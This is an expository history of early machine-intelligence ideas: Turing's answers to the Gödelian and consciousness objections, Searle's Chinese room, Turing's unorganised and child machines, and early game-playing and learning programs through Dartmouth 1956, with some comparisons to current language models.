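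In a talk of about 1951, Turing granted that a machine that never errs must leave unanswered some questions that a mathematician could answer. But mathematicians also make mistakes, which he thought inseparable from their ability to find an entirely new method. The machines he wanted to build would sometimes be wrong too. Gödel's theorem applies to systems that never contradict themselves, so it gives no reason to think that a fallible machine must do worse than a fallible person.

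Krajewski suggests in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020) that Turing simply thought robots were worth building even if they had limits. This understates Turing's position, because he gave reasons to doubt that the limits made machines inferior to people.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that his answer has held up well. Claude makes mistakes, and Lean rejects any steps it proposes that do not follow. Gödel's theorem applies to Lean, which must be consistent to be useful, but Claude and Lean together still proved a theorem that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859.

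### Lucas against Good

Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem proves "that minds cannot be explained as machines". His argument has three premises:

1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula G that it cannot produce as true.
3. A human being can see that G is true.

Lucas concluded that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* he wrote that almost every mathematical logician he had asked admitted to similar thoughts. But Krajewski reports that most mathematical logicians now think the argument is wrong.

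Good suspected a loophole from the start, because he felt that metaphysical arguments can sometimes prove mathematical results but never the other way round. His first attempt to find it, published in *New Scientist* in 1965, contained an error that he later acknowledged. He tried again in *Human and Machine Logic* (1967), using a game of one-upmanship. A computer runs a program F that prints the theorems of some system. A human opponent works out its Gödel formula G and wins the round. The computer's makers then add G to the axioms, which gives a stronger program with a new Gödel formula, and the human wins again.

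Good called this a hollow victory. Gödel's method for constructing G is mechanical, so a second computer could take over the human's job. The original computer could even apply the method to itself and print the endless series of formulas.

The system that contains the whole series has its own Gödel formula, however, so the process continues. Numbering the further systems requires numbers beyond all the ordinary ones, starting with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on to 2ω and far past it. Good pictured a line of gods, all called Zeus, each made by a further Zeus. Turing had studied systems extended in this way in his 1938 doctoral thesis, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which *The Essential Turing* reprints.

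Staying ahead therefore depends on inventing names for ever larger such numbers. Logicians call that process creative, but Good believed that a sufficiently well-written program could go as far as any person. Defenders of the mind who say that a given program can always be improved must describe the improvement to make their case, and someone can then program it.

In his rejoinder, also called *Human and Machine Logic* (republished in 2003), Lucas protests that he had proposed a matching game, not a contest of superiority. A mechanist names one machine as the equal of one particular person, and the person shows that they are not equal by producing a formula that the machine cannot. Lucas considers it irrelevant that a second computer could also produce the formula, because nobody had put that computer forward as the person's equal. He concludes that the mind is "not effortlessly superior,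 but incontrovertibly unequal".

Good answered Lucas in *Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring* (1969). According to Douglas Hofstadter, who popularised the subject in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the note holds that Lucas's argument has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem, and that Lucas should have put transfinite counting (counting beyond ω) in his title instead.

Lucas was right that the second computer does not make the first one a match for a person. The weak point in his argument is the premise that a person can see that G is true, which requires knowing that the machine is consistent. If the machine can match everything the person can do in mathematics, knowing that it is consistent amounts to knowing that one's own mathematical thinking will never lead to a contradiction, and people have no such guarantee. Good mentioned in brackets in his opening paragraph that the man will believe G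 if he believes the system is consistent, but he did not base his argument on this condition.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had made this criticism in 1960, before Lucas published. Krajewski argues that a person could be a machine despite Gödel's theorem, either a consistent one that cannot know it is, or an inconsistent one. Gödel himself thought his theorem left room for a machine equal to human mathematical intuition. People might even discover such a machine by experiment, but they could never prove that it was equal. The American logician Emil Post had written much the same in 1941. He thought the theorem implies only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can.

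Language models make this more than hypothetical, because training can produce a machine that nobody has specified line by line and whose consistency nobody can guarantee.

### Penrose's revival

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that human mathematicians do not discover truths by following any procedure they could know to be sound, meaning that it never proves a falsehood. If they did, they could construct the procedure's Gödel formula and see that it was true, although the procedure could not prove it. He also speculated that the physics of the brain at the quantum level involves something no computer can calculate.

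Penrose's critics, including Putnam and the logician Solomon Feferman, answered that mathematicians may be using a procedure that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose thought this implausible, but that is an opinion about mathematicians and does not follow from Gödel's theorem. Putnam wrote that Penrose "mistakenly believes that he has a philosophical disagreement with the logical community", meaning that Penrose had made an error in logic.

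Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, quotes Penrose's view that none of his hostile critics had grasped the argument's full significance. The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse" (*A Note on the Lucas Argument*, 2020). The argument fails as a proof that people are not machines. Penrose's conjecture about physics could still be true, but it would need separate evidence.

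### Jefferson's sonnet

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, a colleague at Manchester, raised the objection from consciousness in his Lister Oration of 1949. He argued that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. No mechanism, he said, could feel pleasure at its successes or "grief when its valves fuse", though it could easily be made to signal such feelings artificially.

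Turing attacked the assumption that right answers are no evidence of thought. He wrote that Jefferson's view, in its most extreme form, implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, each of us can be sure only of our own thoughts. To avoid arguing about this endlessly, people follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it would not scan. The machine agrees that "a winter's day" would scan, but says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance"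 if it could keep answering like this.

Current language models can sustain the kind of conversation Turing imagined, but the dispute over machine consciousness continues, partly because he answered only the extreme form of the objection. People credit each other with feelings because of their similar bodies and brains and common ancestry, as well as their behaviour. One can therefore doubt that a machine feels anything without doubting that other people do. A language model's remarks about its feelings are also weak evidence, since it has learned from a vast amount of writing by people describing theirs.

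Turing admitted that consciousness is mysterious, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines can think. Good was even less troubled by consciousness. One objection was that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel no pleasure or pain. Good replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain.

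### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle offered an argument that does not depend on feelings. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with an English rulebook, and people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and hands back other shapes, which, unknown to him, are excellent answers. He is in much the same position as the operator in Turing's chess game of 1948.

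Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, however good the answers are.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system. Understanding, if there is any, belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, just as a person may understand Chinese although no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would still not understand Chinese, even though the whole system would then be inside him.

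Defenders of the reply answer that the memorised rules could amount to a second mind in the same head, one that can discuss Chinese poetry even though the man cannot translate a line of it. They dispute Searle's premise that if the man does not understand Chinese, nothing else in the room does. Searle thought this premise obvious, and his argument depends on the reader finding it obvious too.

The programs in question are too large for anyone to have a reliable intuition about what they would or would not understand. LLaMA-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Turing's test, needs roughly two steps of arithmetic for each of its 405 billion stored numbers to produce a single word or part of a word. A man doing one step a second would take about 25,000 years to produce each one. This takes away much of the reason for being sure that the room doesn't understand Chinese, though it doesn't show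 that it does.

Searle believed that a machine could think, and that the brain was one that did so because of its biology. He denied only that a program could be enough for thought by itself. His argument also sets no limit on what a computer can do, since the answers from his Chinese room are as good as a native speaker's.

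## Turing's learning machines

In February 1947 Turing asked the London Mathematical Society to imagine a computer that could change some of its own instructions when there was good reason to. After a time the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", and the machine might still be getting the results its makers wanted, but more efficiently. Turing compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work. He thought people would then have to admit that the machine showed intelligence.

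A program that rewrites itself needs a way to tell good changes from bad, and Turing conceded that the power to rewrite "does not get us very far". He thought the machine should also learn from people. Every mathematician has had a long training, so it seemed unfair to him to expect a machine to work out all its methods alone. He thought chess would be a good start, because the opponent's moves automatically bring the machine into contact with a person. He estimated the brain's memory at about ten thousand million binary digits (0s and 1s), but hoped that a few million would be enough for real progress in a narrow field.

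Later that year the National Physical Laboratory gave him leave to study in Cambridge whether a machine could learn from experience. His report, *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), first considers replacing a whole man with machinery, part by part, and letting the machine roam the countryside to find things out. Turing thought this method "sure" but far too slow, and dangerous to ordinary citizens. He preferred to educate a brain with almost no body. He wrote that a machine straight from the factory could not compete with a university graduate, because other people had been modifying the graduate's behaviour for twenty years.

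Turing believed that a baby's cortex, the outer part of the brain, starts in much the same state as a machine straight from the factory. French and English people speak differently because of their training, and he saw no need to suppose their brains had developed differently. A largely random cortex would also take few genes to specify. So he looked for simple machines that start out disordered and acquire a function through training, and called them unorganised machines.

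### Networks wired at random

The A-type machine is a network of identical units, each in state 0 or 1. A central clock makes them all update together. Each unit takes its two inputs from randomly chosen units, possibly including itself. At every tick, the unit multiplies its inputs and subtracts the product from 1, so it outputs 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

Take a network of three units. Unit 1 has itself and unit 2 as inputs, unit 2 has itself and unit 3, and unit 3 has itself and unit 1. If they start at 1, 1, 0, then at the next tick:

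- unit 1 becomes 1 − (1 × 1) = 0
- unit 2 becomes 1 − (1 × 0) = 1
- unit 3 becomes 1 − (0 × 1) = 1

The table continues this run and adds a second one, with the same wiring but a different start.

| Tick | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 1 1 | 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 | 0 0 0 |

In the first run, a single 0 travels round the network and comes back every three ticks. In the second, all three units soon alternate between 0 and 1 together. Three units allow only eight combinations of 0s and 1s, so the network must start repeating itself within eight ticks. A network of N units has 2<sup>N</sup> combinations, and Turing expected large networks to behave in very complicated ways. He called the A-type "about the simplest model of a nervous system" with randomly arranged neurons.

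An A-type network cannot be adjusted after it is wired. Turing's B-type network adds a switch to every connection, made from three more units of the same kind. Two of them feed each other and so hold a value, and the third combines that value with the incoming signal. If the held value is 1, the switch turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the held value is 0, the switch always outputs 1. This effectively cuts the connection, because the receiving unit multiplies its inputs and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Turing also showed how to add two inputs to each switch so that a trainer could set it from outside.

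### What the B-type can compute

Turing wrote that a B-type network with enough units and the right settings would "do any required job", and could even become a universal machine with a limited memory, but he left out the proof. In *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism*, Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) found that the claim is false. Their counterexample is "exclusive or", an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

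Teuscher and Sanchez, in *A Revival of Turing's Forgotten Connectionist Ideas*, explain why it fails. Suppose signals x and y reach a unit through two connected switches. Both arrive reversed, as 1 − x and 1 − y, so the unit outputs

1 − (1 − x)(1 − y)

This is 1 whenever x or y is 1, so the unit is an ordinary "or". If the trainer cuts one connection, the unit copies the other signal, and if the trainer cuts both, it outputs 0. Turning an input on never turns the output off in any of these cases, and the same is true of any network built from such units. Exclusive or has to turn off when the second input comes on, so a B-type network cannot compute it, at least while its switches stay as the trainer left them.

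In his notes to Turing's report, Copeland adds that a B-type network cannot even reproduce its own input. This is a mistake, since a unit with one connection cut does that. Turing's example of a trained B-type network passes signals on with a delay of four ticks.

There are several ways to repair the design. Copeland and Proudfoot put two switches on each connection, so that the second reversal undoes the first. Teuscher and Sanchez use one extra unit to reverse the signal. In *Unorganized machines and the brain*, Craig Webster, who worked out examples of such networks in 1994, leaves some connections without a switch. His repair is the most economical, because it uses only parts that Turing had already described.

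Webster also points out that a switch can alternate between its two settings without interference. This happens when the two units that hold the value start out equal, because both then flip at every tick. Turing had listed this case, but Copeland and Proudfoot recognise two settings and hold that only interference can make a switch alternate between them. In *Copeland and Proudfoot miss the mark*, Webster also objects that their later article for *Scientific American* passed off a switch that leaves signals unchanged as Turing's own.

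### Training with pleasure and pain

The machine Turing trained was the P-type, named after pleasure and pain. It is a Turing machine with no tape and with gaps in its table of instructions. Each line of the table belongs to a numbered situation and gives an action and a control digit, 0 or 1, which determines the next situation. In a machine with N situations, the number of the next situation is the remainder when twice the present number plus the control digit is divided by N.

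Where the table is missing a digit, the machine picks one at random and enters it tentatively. A pain signal from the teacher cancels all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal makes them all permanent. Turing suggested keeping the table by hand, with tentative entries in pencil and permanent ones in ink. His example has five situations and starts in situation 3.

| Situation | Action | Control digit | Next situation |
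|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | B | blank, so the machine picks 0 | 2 × 3 + 0 = 6, remainder 1 |
| 1 | A | blank, so the machine picks 1 | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 |
| 3 | B | tentative 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | tentative 1 | 3 |

The machine now repeats B, A, B, A until the teacher applies pain, which erases both digits. Back in situation 1, it picks again, gets 0 this time and moves on to situation 2. If the teacher had applied pleasure instead, both digits would have become permanent and the machine would have been stuck in the loop, because in this design pain erases only tentative entries. Each signal acts on all the tentative entries at once, so a reward for one good choice also makes permanent any bad ones made since the last signal.

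Turing trained a larger P-type machine on paper, with about a thousand situations and an added memory, until it worked as a universal machine. He first let it run under continuous pain and recorded thousands of its visible actions. He used this record to reconstruct its table and work out how to fill the gaps. He then let it wander from situation to situation, rewarding the choices he wanted and punishing the others.

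Turing found his method of training the machine "perhaps a little disappointing", because nobody teaches a child that way. He had worked out how the machine operated, as if breaking a cipher, and then used the pleasure and pain signals to write in a program he already had. The experiment shows that these two signals are enough to install a program, but the teacher supplied all the intelligence. In 1950 Turing called the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

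Turing could not test many of his ideas with pencil and paper. He hoped that a machine which had learnt to add would reuse that routine when it learnt to multiply. He also suspected that a P-type machine would pick up habits like the use of irregular verbs, which people get right without being able to state the rule. Experiments with the A- and B-type networks were even more laborious. He planned to put the machine and a fixed teaching policy on an electronic computer, let them run, and then "break in as a kind of 'inspector of schools'". But once he had a computer at Manchester, he used it to study biological growth, and Copeland found no sign that he ever simulated a network on it.

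Even a perfectly trained universal machine would only have acquired what Turing called discipline, the ability to carry out any order. Intelligence also required initiative, which he thought was largely a matter of searching for a number, a proof or a program with some desired property. There are far too many possible programs to try one by one. He thought an isolated person would not get far, and described the search for new techniques as the work of the whole human community. Each member spends about twenty years learning what others have found and may then add a little.

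### The child machine

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives a practical reason for teaching a machine: programming it entirely by hand would take too long. Turing doubted that a machine would need more than 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits of memory to play the imitation game well. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his rate might fill that memory in fifty years "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket".

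Turing wrote that an adult mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. One could therefore write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, because so little mechanism would be easy to program. The first child machine would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This resembles evolution, but Turing expected it to be faster because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. As *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points out, he presented this research as the way to make the imitation game succeed.

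Turing's rule for reward and punishment was now more general than in the P-type machine. A punishment should make the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward should make them more likely to. But he thought these signals could only be part of the teaching, because each one gives the pupil a single yes or no. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. The first four lines contain about 126 letters and spaces. With 27 possibilities for each, a pupil who knew no English would need about 600 yes-or-no answers to learn them.

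The teacher therefore also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. One version of Turing's child machine has a built-in system of logic. It stores "Teacher says 'Do your homework now'" as a fact, along with "Everything that teacher says is true". From these it derives the order itself and starts on its homework. Turing left open whether logic should be built in at all. He also left open whether to begin with chess or to give the machine good sense organs and teach it English, and thought both were worth trying.

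### The schoolmaster and the random tape

Turing gave his fullest design for a learning machine in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from about 1951 for a BBC radio discussion programme. The machine keeps a chronological record of everything said to it, everything it has said and every move it has made in a game. It also has what Turing called "indexes of experiences", which might include an alphabetical list of words with the times they occurred and a list of patterns of stones on part of a Go board.

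When the machine has to choose, it looks up features of the present situation in the indexes, finds what it did in similar cases and checks whether the outcome was good or bad. These results may conflict. Turing suggested that the machine could at first take the option with the most votes, and might later learn a better rule from experience. He expected even a crude rule to work tolerably well, because engineers often solve problems by crude rules of thumb.

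The schoolmaster has two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. In time the machine also learns to treat whatever has regularly accompanied pleasure as good and whatever has regularly accompanied pain as bad, so signs of the schoolmaster's anger can replace the pain key. The schoolmaster must be competent but know nothing in detail about the mechanism. A mechanic may repair the machine, or return it to an earlier state and ask the schoolmaster to repeat the lessons, but may not teach. This arrangement guards against what Turing called cheating, in which the makers plan the outcome of the lessons in advance. Under it, Turing could not have trained the P-type machine himself. He did not want to impose the arrangement during early experiments, since its purpose was to prove the mechanic's good faith.

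He also wanted each machine to have a tape of random 0s and 1s, in equal numbers, to settle some of its choices. An experimenter could then secretly help a machine by forcing the choice at, say, ten points. The chance that an unaided machine makes the same ten choices by luck is

½ × ½ × … × ½ (ten times) = 1/1,024

So among 1,024 unaided machines with the same schooling, one on average would develop as well as the helped machine. The chance that a group of that size contains at least one is about 63 per cent. With twenty forced choices, the average would be one in about a million.

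By this calculation, an experimenter who forces ten choices contributes about as much as one who educates a thousand machines and keeps the best. Turing said the figure could not be exact. "Degree of development" is a matter of opinion, and the helped machine might also have been lucky in its other choices. Some machines could do as well by a different route, which would make success more common than one in 1,024.

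### The claim that Turing anticipated connectionism

Connectionism is the study of computing with artificial neural networks. Copeland and Proudfoot argue that Turing was probably the first person to consider building computers from simple, neuron-like units connected largely at random and then organising them by training. The Americans Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 what networks of idealised neurons could compute, but had said very little about learning. Turing also foresaw the later practice of simulating both the network and its training on an ordinary computer.

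This is a good case for Turing's priority, but Copeland goes too far when he calls the 1948 report a "blueprint" for much of connectionism. Turing had no general procedure for setting the switches of a B-type network, and each switch could only connect or disconnect. As Copeland and Proudfoot themselves point out, later researchers succeeded by giving each connection a strength that training could raise or lower a little at a time, so that a network could improve gradually.

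Teuscher and Sanchez trained their repaired networks by imitating evolution, a form of search that Turing had mentioned in the report. They bred a population of 50 networks, each with 100 units, until the wiring was suitable, and then changed only the switches. The result correctly sorted twenty patterns of 16 by 16 dots into Xs and Os. The method could handle only fairly simple problems of this sort in a reasonable time.

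The report had almost no influence on the people who founded the field. Turing worried that it was "a bit thin for a year's time off", and Sir Charles Darwin, the Laboratory's director, dismissed it as a schoolboy's essay. It stayed unpublished until 1968. Copeland and Proudfoot searched the work of the early British and American researchers and found no mention of Turing's networks. Frank Rosenblatt presented his perceptron, an early trainable network, at the National Physical Laboratory in 1958, apparently without having heard of Turing's networks. The 1968 printing and a second in 1969 attracted little discussion, and *Evolving A-Type Artificial Neural Networks* (2011) reports that only a few researchers have continued the work since.

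Today's neural networks therefore do not descend from Turing's. His ideas about teaching reached a wide audience through the 1950 paper, but that paper does not describe his networks.

### The child machine and today's models

Like the child machine, language models start with few built-in facts and get almost all their abilities from training. *Formal Raising* (2026) treats Turing's proposal as the origin of "model raising", or guiding an AI system through a planned development. It also links the teacher's ignorance of the machine's workings to developers' partial understanding of what training produces. However, Turing's schoolmaster would agree not to learn how the machine worked, to keep the experiment fair, whereas developers want to understand their models.

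*Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (2025) describes the first stage of training as predicting the next piece of a text. This stage is very unlike school, because no teacher talks to the model or notices what it has misunderstood, and the model is trained on far more text than any child could read. Rewards usually come afterwards, when developers reinforce answers that people or automatic checks have marked as good. Turing's argument about "Casabianca" helps to explain this order, since the next word of a text gives the learner the correct answer, while a reward only indicates how well the learner did.

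Turing's estimate of the memory required looks much too low so far. LLaMA-3.1-405B would need about 400 times his figure even if each of its parameters took only one bit, though a much smaller program might also be able to pass the imitation game.

Current models least resemble Turing's learning machines in how they learn from being told things. *The Parameters of Educability* (2024) distinguishes between learning from examples and learning from instruction, and argues that present AI essentially has only the first ability. This understates what current models can do, since they can apply a rule that a user has just typed. But the rule normally lasts only for that conversation and leaves the model's stored numbers unchanged, whereas Turing's child machine would have added it to its established facts. To help a model remember earlier conversations, developers often save notes from them and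 have software look up the relevant ones. This method is much closer to Turing's indexes of 1951 than to his networks of 1948.

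## The first programs and artificial nerve networks, 1948 to 1973

In his IBM lecture of December 1958, Good distinguished two ways of designing an intelligent machine. A designer could analyse something that people need intelligence for, such as chess, and write a program that does it, or could imitate the physiology of the brain. Good pointed out that someone might copy the brain's structure without understanding it, and so imitate intelligence without first understanding what it is. Turing had tried both ways, with his chess rules and with his unorganised machines, but most of the work Good knew of went into programs.

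### Chess by look-ahead

In 1948 Turing and the economist David Champernowne wrote a set of rules for choosing chess moves, called the Turochamp, and worked through them by hand. Copeland and Proudfoot report that it beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner. Turing started to program it for the Manchester computer but never finished. Bowden's *Faster Than Thought* (1953) includes a full set of Turing's chess rules and the record of a game.

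The rules use look-ahead search. The machine lists its own possible moves and the opponent's replies to each, scores the resulting positions, and works backwards, assuming the opponent will choose the reply worst for the machine. Turing counted a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3½, a rook as 5 and a queen as 10, and divided White's total by Black's. He preferred this ratio to the difference because it favours exchanges for the side that is ahead. A lead of 20 to 15 gives a ratio of 1.33, but exchanging queens changes it to 10 to 5, or 2.

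Suppose each side has 20 points and the machine, playing White, is choosing between two moves.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score | Value of White's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a pawn | Black takes the queen | 10/19 = 0.53 | **0.53** |
| | Black does something else | 20/19 = 1.05 | |
| A quiet move | Black's rook takes a pawn | 19/20 = 0.95 | **0.95** |
| | Black also moves quietly | 20/20 = 1.00 | |

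Without the replies, taking the pawn looks better. With them, it is worth only 0.53, so the machine makes the quiet move.

Stopping after one reply can still mislead. If White can recapture the rook, that line ends at 19/15 = 1.27, and Black would do better to make a quiet move. Turing's rules therefore required examining every White move and every Black reply, then following only checkmates and the more promising captures until none remained. Such rules, which programmers call heuristics, narrow a search at the risk of missing something.

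Early in a game, most moves leave the two sides equal in material, so Turing used a second score to choose between them. It adds up the square roots of the number of moves each piece can make, with small bonuses for defended pieces and advanced pawns. It also includes a penalty for an exposed king, based on how many moves a queen could make from the king's square. In the printed game, White opens by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and Turing recorded a gain of 4.2, which is the figure his rules give.

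| Change on the board | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The queen has 4 moves instead of none | +2.0 |
| The king's bishop has 5 moves instead of none | +2.2 |
| The king's knight has 3 moves instead of 2 | +0.3 |
| The king has 1 move instead of none | +1.0 |
| A queen in the king's place would have 2 moves | −1.4 |
| The pawn is two ranks further on | +0.4 |
| No piece defends the pawn any longer | −0.3 |
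| Total | +4.2 |

The opponent was a weak player who did not know the rules White was following, but White still lost, resigning after Black's 29th move. White's queen had just taken a pawn, a move Turing annotated with "Fiddling while Rome burns!" A Black rook then pinned the queen against White's king. The rules did not search far enough ahead to find the loss of the queen, which would come a move after the pin.

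Turing called his chess system "a caricature of my own play" because he had based it on observing his own thinking. But he rejected the claim that nobody can program a machine to play better than they do. He compared it to the claim that no animal can swallow an animal heavier than itself. Both claims sound right, but as far as he knew, both were false.

In November 1951, Dietrich Prinz of the Manchester firm Ferranti wrote the first chess program to run on a computer. It could only find a checkmate in two moves, which it did by trying every move. On one problem it took fifteen minutes and tried about 450 moves, roughly 100 of them illegal. It spent much of that time testing whether a king was in check.

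### Draughts, and programs that learn

Christopher Strachey, then a schoolmaster, wrote a program in 1951 to play draughts, a simpler game than chess, on the cut-down version of the ACE. The program failed the first time because of his errors, and when he came back with a corrected version, the engineers had altered the machine. He got it working at Manchester in mid-1952, with Turing's encouragement.

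Strachey stored the board as three numbers of 32 binary digits, with one digit for each square in use. One number marked Black's pieces, a second White's, and a third the kings of either colour. Multiplying Black's number by 2<sup>4</sup> shifts every piece four squares along at once, and comparing the result with the empty squares picks out the legal moves in that direction.

The program considered about ten moves a second, and a player has about ten to choose from at each turn. Looking three moves ahead therefore meant considering about 1,000 moves, which took between one and two minutes. Looking six moves ahead would have meant considering about a million, which would have taken more than a day. This growth, called the "combinatorial explosion", was a problem for every program of the period that relied on search.

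Some games avoid this problem because mathematicians have analysed them completely. In nim, players take turns to remove any number of matches from one heap, and in one version whoever takes the last match wins. A player can always win by leaving heaps whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every column, such as 5, 7, 3 and 1 (101, 111, 011 and 001). Ferranti built a machine called Nimrod to play nim at the 1951 Festival of Britain, and it later beat West Germany's economics minister three times in a row. Nobody has a formula like this for chess or draughts.

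The first version of Strachey's draughts program gave away its men to delay an opponent's new king. It counted a king as three points and an ordinary man as one, so an opponent's new king lowered its score by two, while losing a man lowered it by only one. When an opposing man was about to become a king, the program offered one of its own men. The rules oblige the opponent to take it, and this pushed the new king just beyond the end of the search. The threat remained on the next move, so the program offered another man. An opponent who noticed could have left a man one move from becoming a king and waited for the program to give away all of its own.

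Strachey thought this fault would have been hard to find without running the program. He made the search continue until two moves in a row contained no capture, and cut a king's value to 2½. The program then played tolerably until the endgame.

Turing had suggested that a chess program could try out different values for the pieces and keep those that gave the best results. Arthur Samuel of IBM did something close to this in checkers (draughts). He took over the essentials of Strachey's program, had his own running by the end of 1952 and added learning in 1955. Samuel's program scored a position by weighted features such as material and mobility. It compared this quick score with the one it got by looking several moves ahead, and when they differed it adjusted the weights to bring the quick score closer to the other. In 1959 Samuel reported that after eight or ten hours of play such a program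 could beat the person who wrote it. Turing had been right to doubt the saying that a program cannot play better than its author, although Samuel still had to supply the features.

Anthony Oettinger, influenced by Turing's ideas, wrote the first learning programs, which ran at Cambridge in 1951. One simulated a small child sent shopping. It tried shops at random, recorded some of the items each one stocked, and went straight to the right shop the next time it was sent for one of those items. Oettinger suggested it could pass a Turing test limited to questions about where to buy things.

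Donald Michie, Good's wartime colleague, showed in 1961 that a machine can learn by reinforcement without a computer. His Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, or MENACE, had about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face, counting rotations and reflections as the same. Each box held beads whose colours stood for the possible moves. Michie drew a bead at random from the box for the current position and made that move. After a win he added three beads of the chosen colour to every box he had used, and after a draw he added one. After a defeat he removed the beads he had drawn.

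Suppose the first box holds four beads each for the centre, a corner and a side. The chance of opening in the centre is 4 in 12, or 33 per cent. If the machine opens there, a win raises the chance to 7 in 15, or 47 per cent, and a loss lowers it to 3 in 11, or 27 per cent.

MENACE had the same weakness as Turing's P-type machine, because a win rewarded the bad moves in a game along with the good ones. But each reward only shifted the odds, so bad moves became less likely over many games, whereas a single pleasure signal made a P-type machine's mistakes permanent. MENACE's matchboxes meet the definition of learning that Good had given, which is changing a procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it.

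### The Logic Theorist

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw applied heuristic search to mathematics with the Logic Theorist, a program they designed in 1955 and had running in 1956. It searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It worked mostly backwards, so to prove a statement Q, it searched its axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form "P implies Q", and then tried to prove P. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in one chapter. One proof was shorter than the original, and Newell, Simon and Shaw submitted a paper listing the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it.

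Newell and Simon then developed the General Problem Solver, which they intended to solve any problem that could be stated in symbols. It solved simple problems, but Muggleton notes that harder ones soon produced too many combinations for it to handle.

### Artificial nerve cells and the Ratio Club

The brain-like devices were based on the model nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. At each tick of a clock, a cell fires if it has enough active inputs to reach its threshold, unless an inhibitory input stops it. With two inputs, a threshold of 2 gives "and" and a threshold of 1 gives "or". Inhibition gives "not", so networks of these cells can perform any logical operation built from the three. McCulloch said in 1948 that he had taken the wrong approach until he saw Turing's 1936 paper, and that he and Pitts had treated the brain as a Turing machine.

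Several people then tried to build something that behaved like an animal. Ashby finished his Homeostat in 1948. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose movement sent current to the other three. If a magnet swung too far, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 randomly arranged settings, and the switching continued until all four magnets came to rest. When Ashby reversed a connection, the machine searched until it was stable again. The four switches had 25<sup>4</sup>, or 390,625, combinations of settings.

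Stability is a much simpler goal than winning at draughts, and blind search quickly becomes hopeless as units are added. If each unit has an even chance of settling and all must settle at the same moment, four units need 16 trials on average and a hundred need about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter built two wheeled "tortoises" in Bristol in 1948 and 1949, each with a light sensor, a touch contact and two valves in place of nerve cells. They steered towards moderate light and away from bright light, and backed off from obstacles. When the battery ran down, bright light no longer repelled them and they could find their way to a lit hutch to recharge. The tortoises needed only two cells to behave in ways that looked purposeful, but the original ones did not learn.

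Ashby and Walter both belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club that the neurologist John Bates founded in London in 1949 for people interested in brains and machines. It had about twenty members and barred professors so that everyone could speak freely. Turing and Good joined soon after it started, and in December 1950 Turing gave a talk there on educating a digital computer. Another member, Albert Uttley, built a small machine with nine light sensors and trained it to recognise T-shaped shadows. People working on the two approaches met at the club several years before the better-known American meeting, but the club had no laboratory and stopped meeting in 1958.

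### Dartmouth, 1956

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer study at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Their proposal named the field "artificial intelligence". They assumed that any feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". This was the approach of analysis, but the agenda also included networks of artificial neurons. People came and went during the summer of 1956, and Newell and Simon brought the Logic Theorist, the most finished work there.

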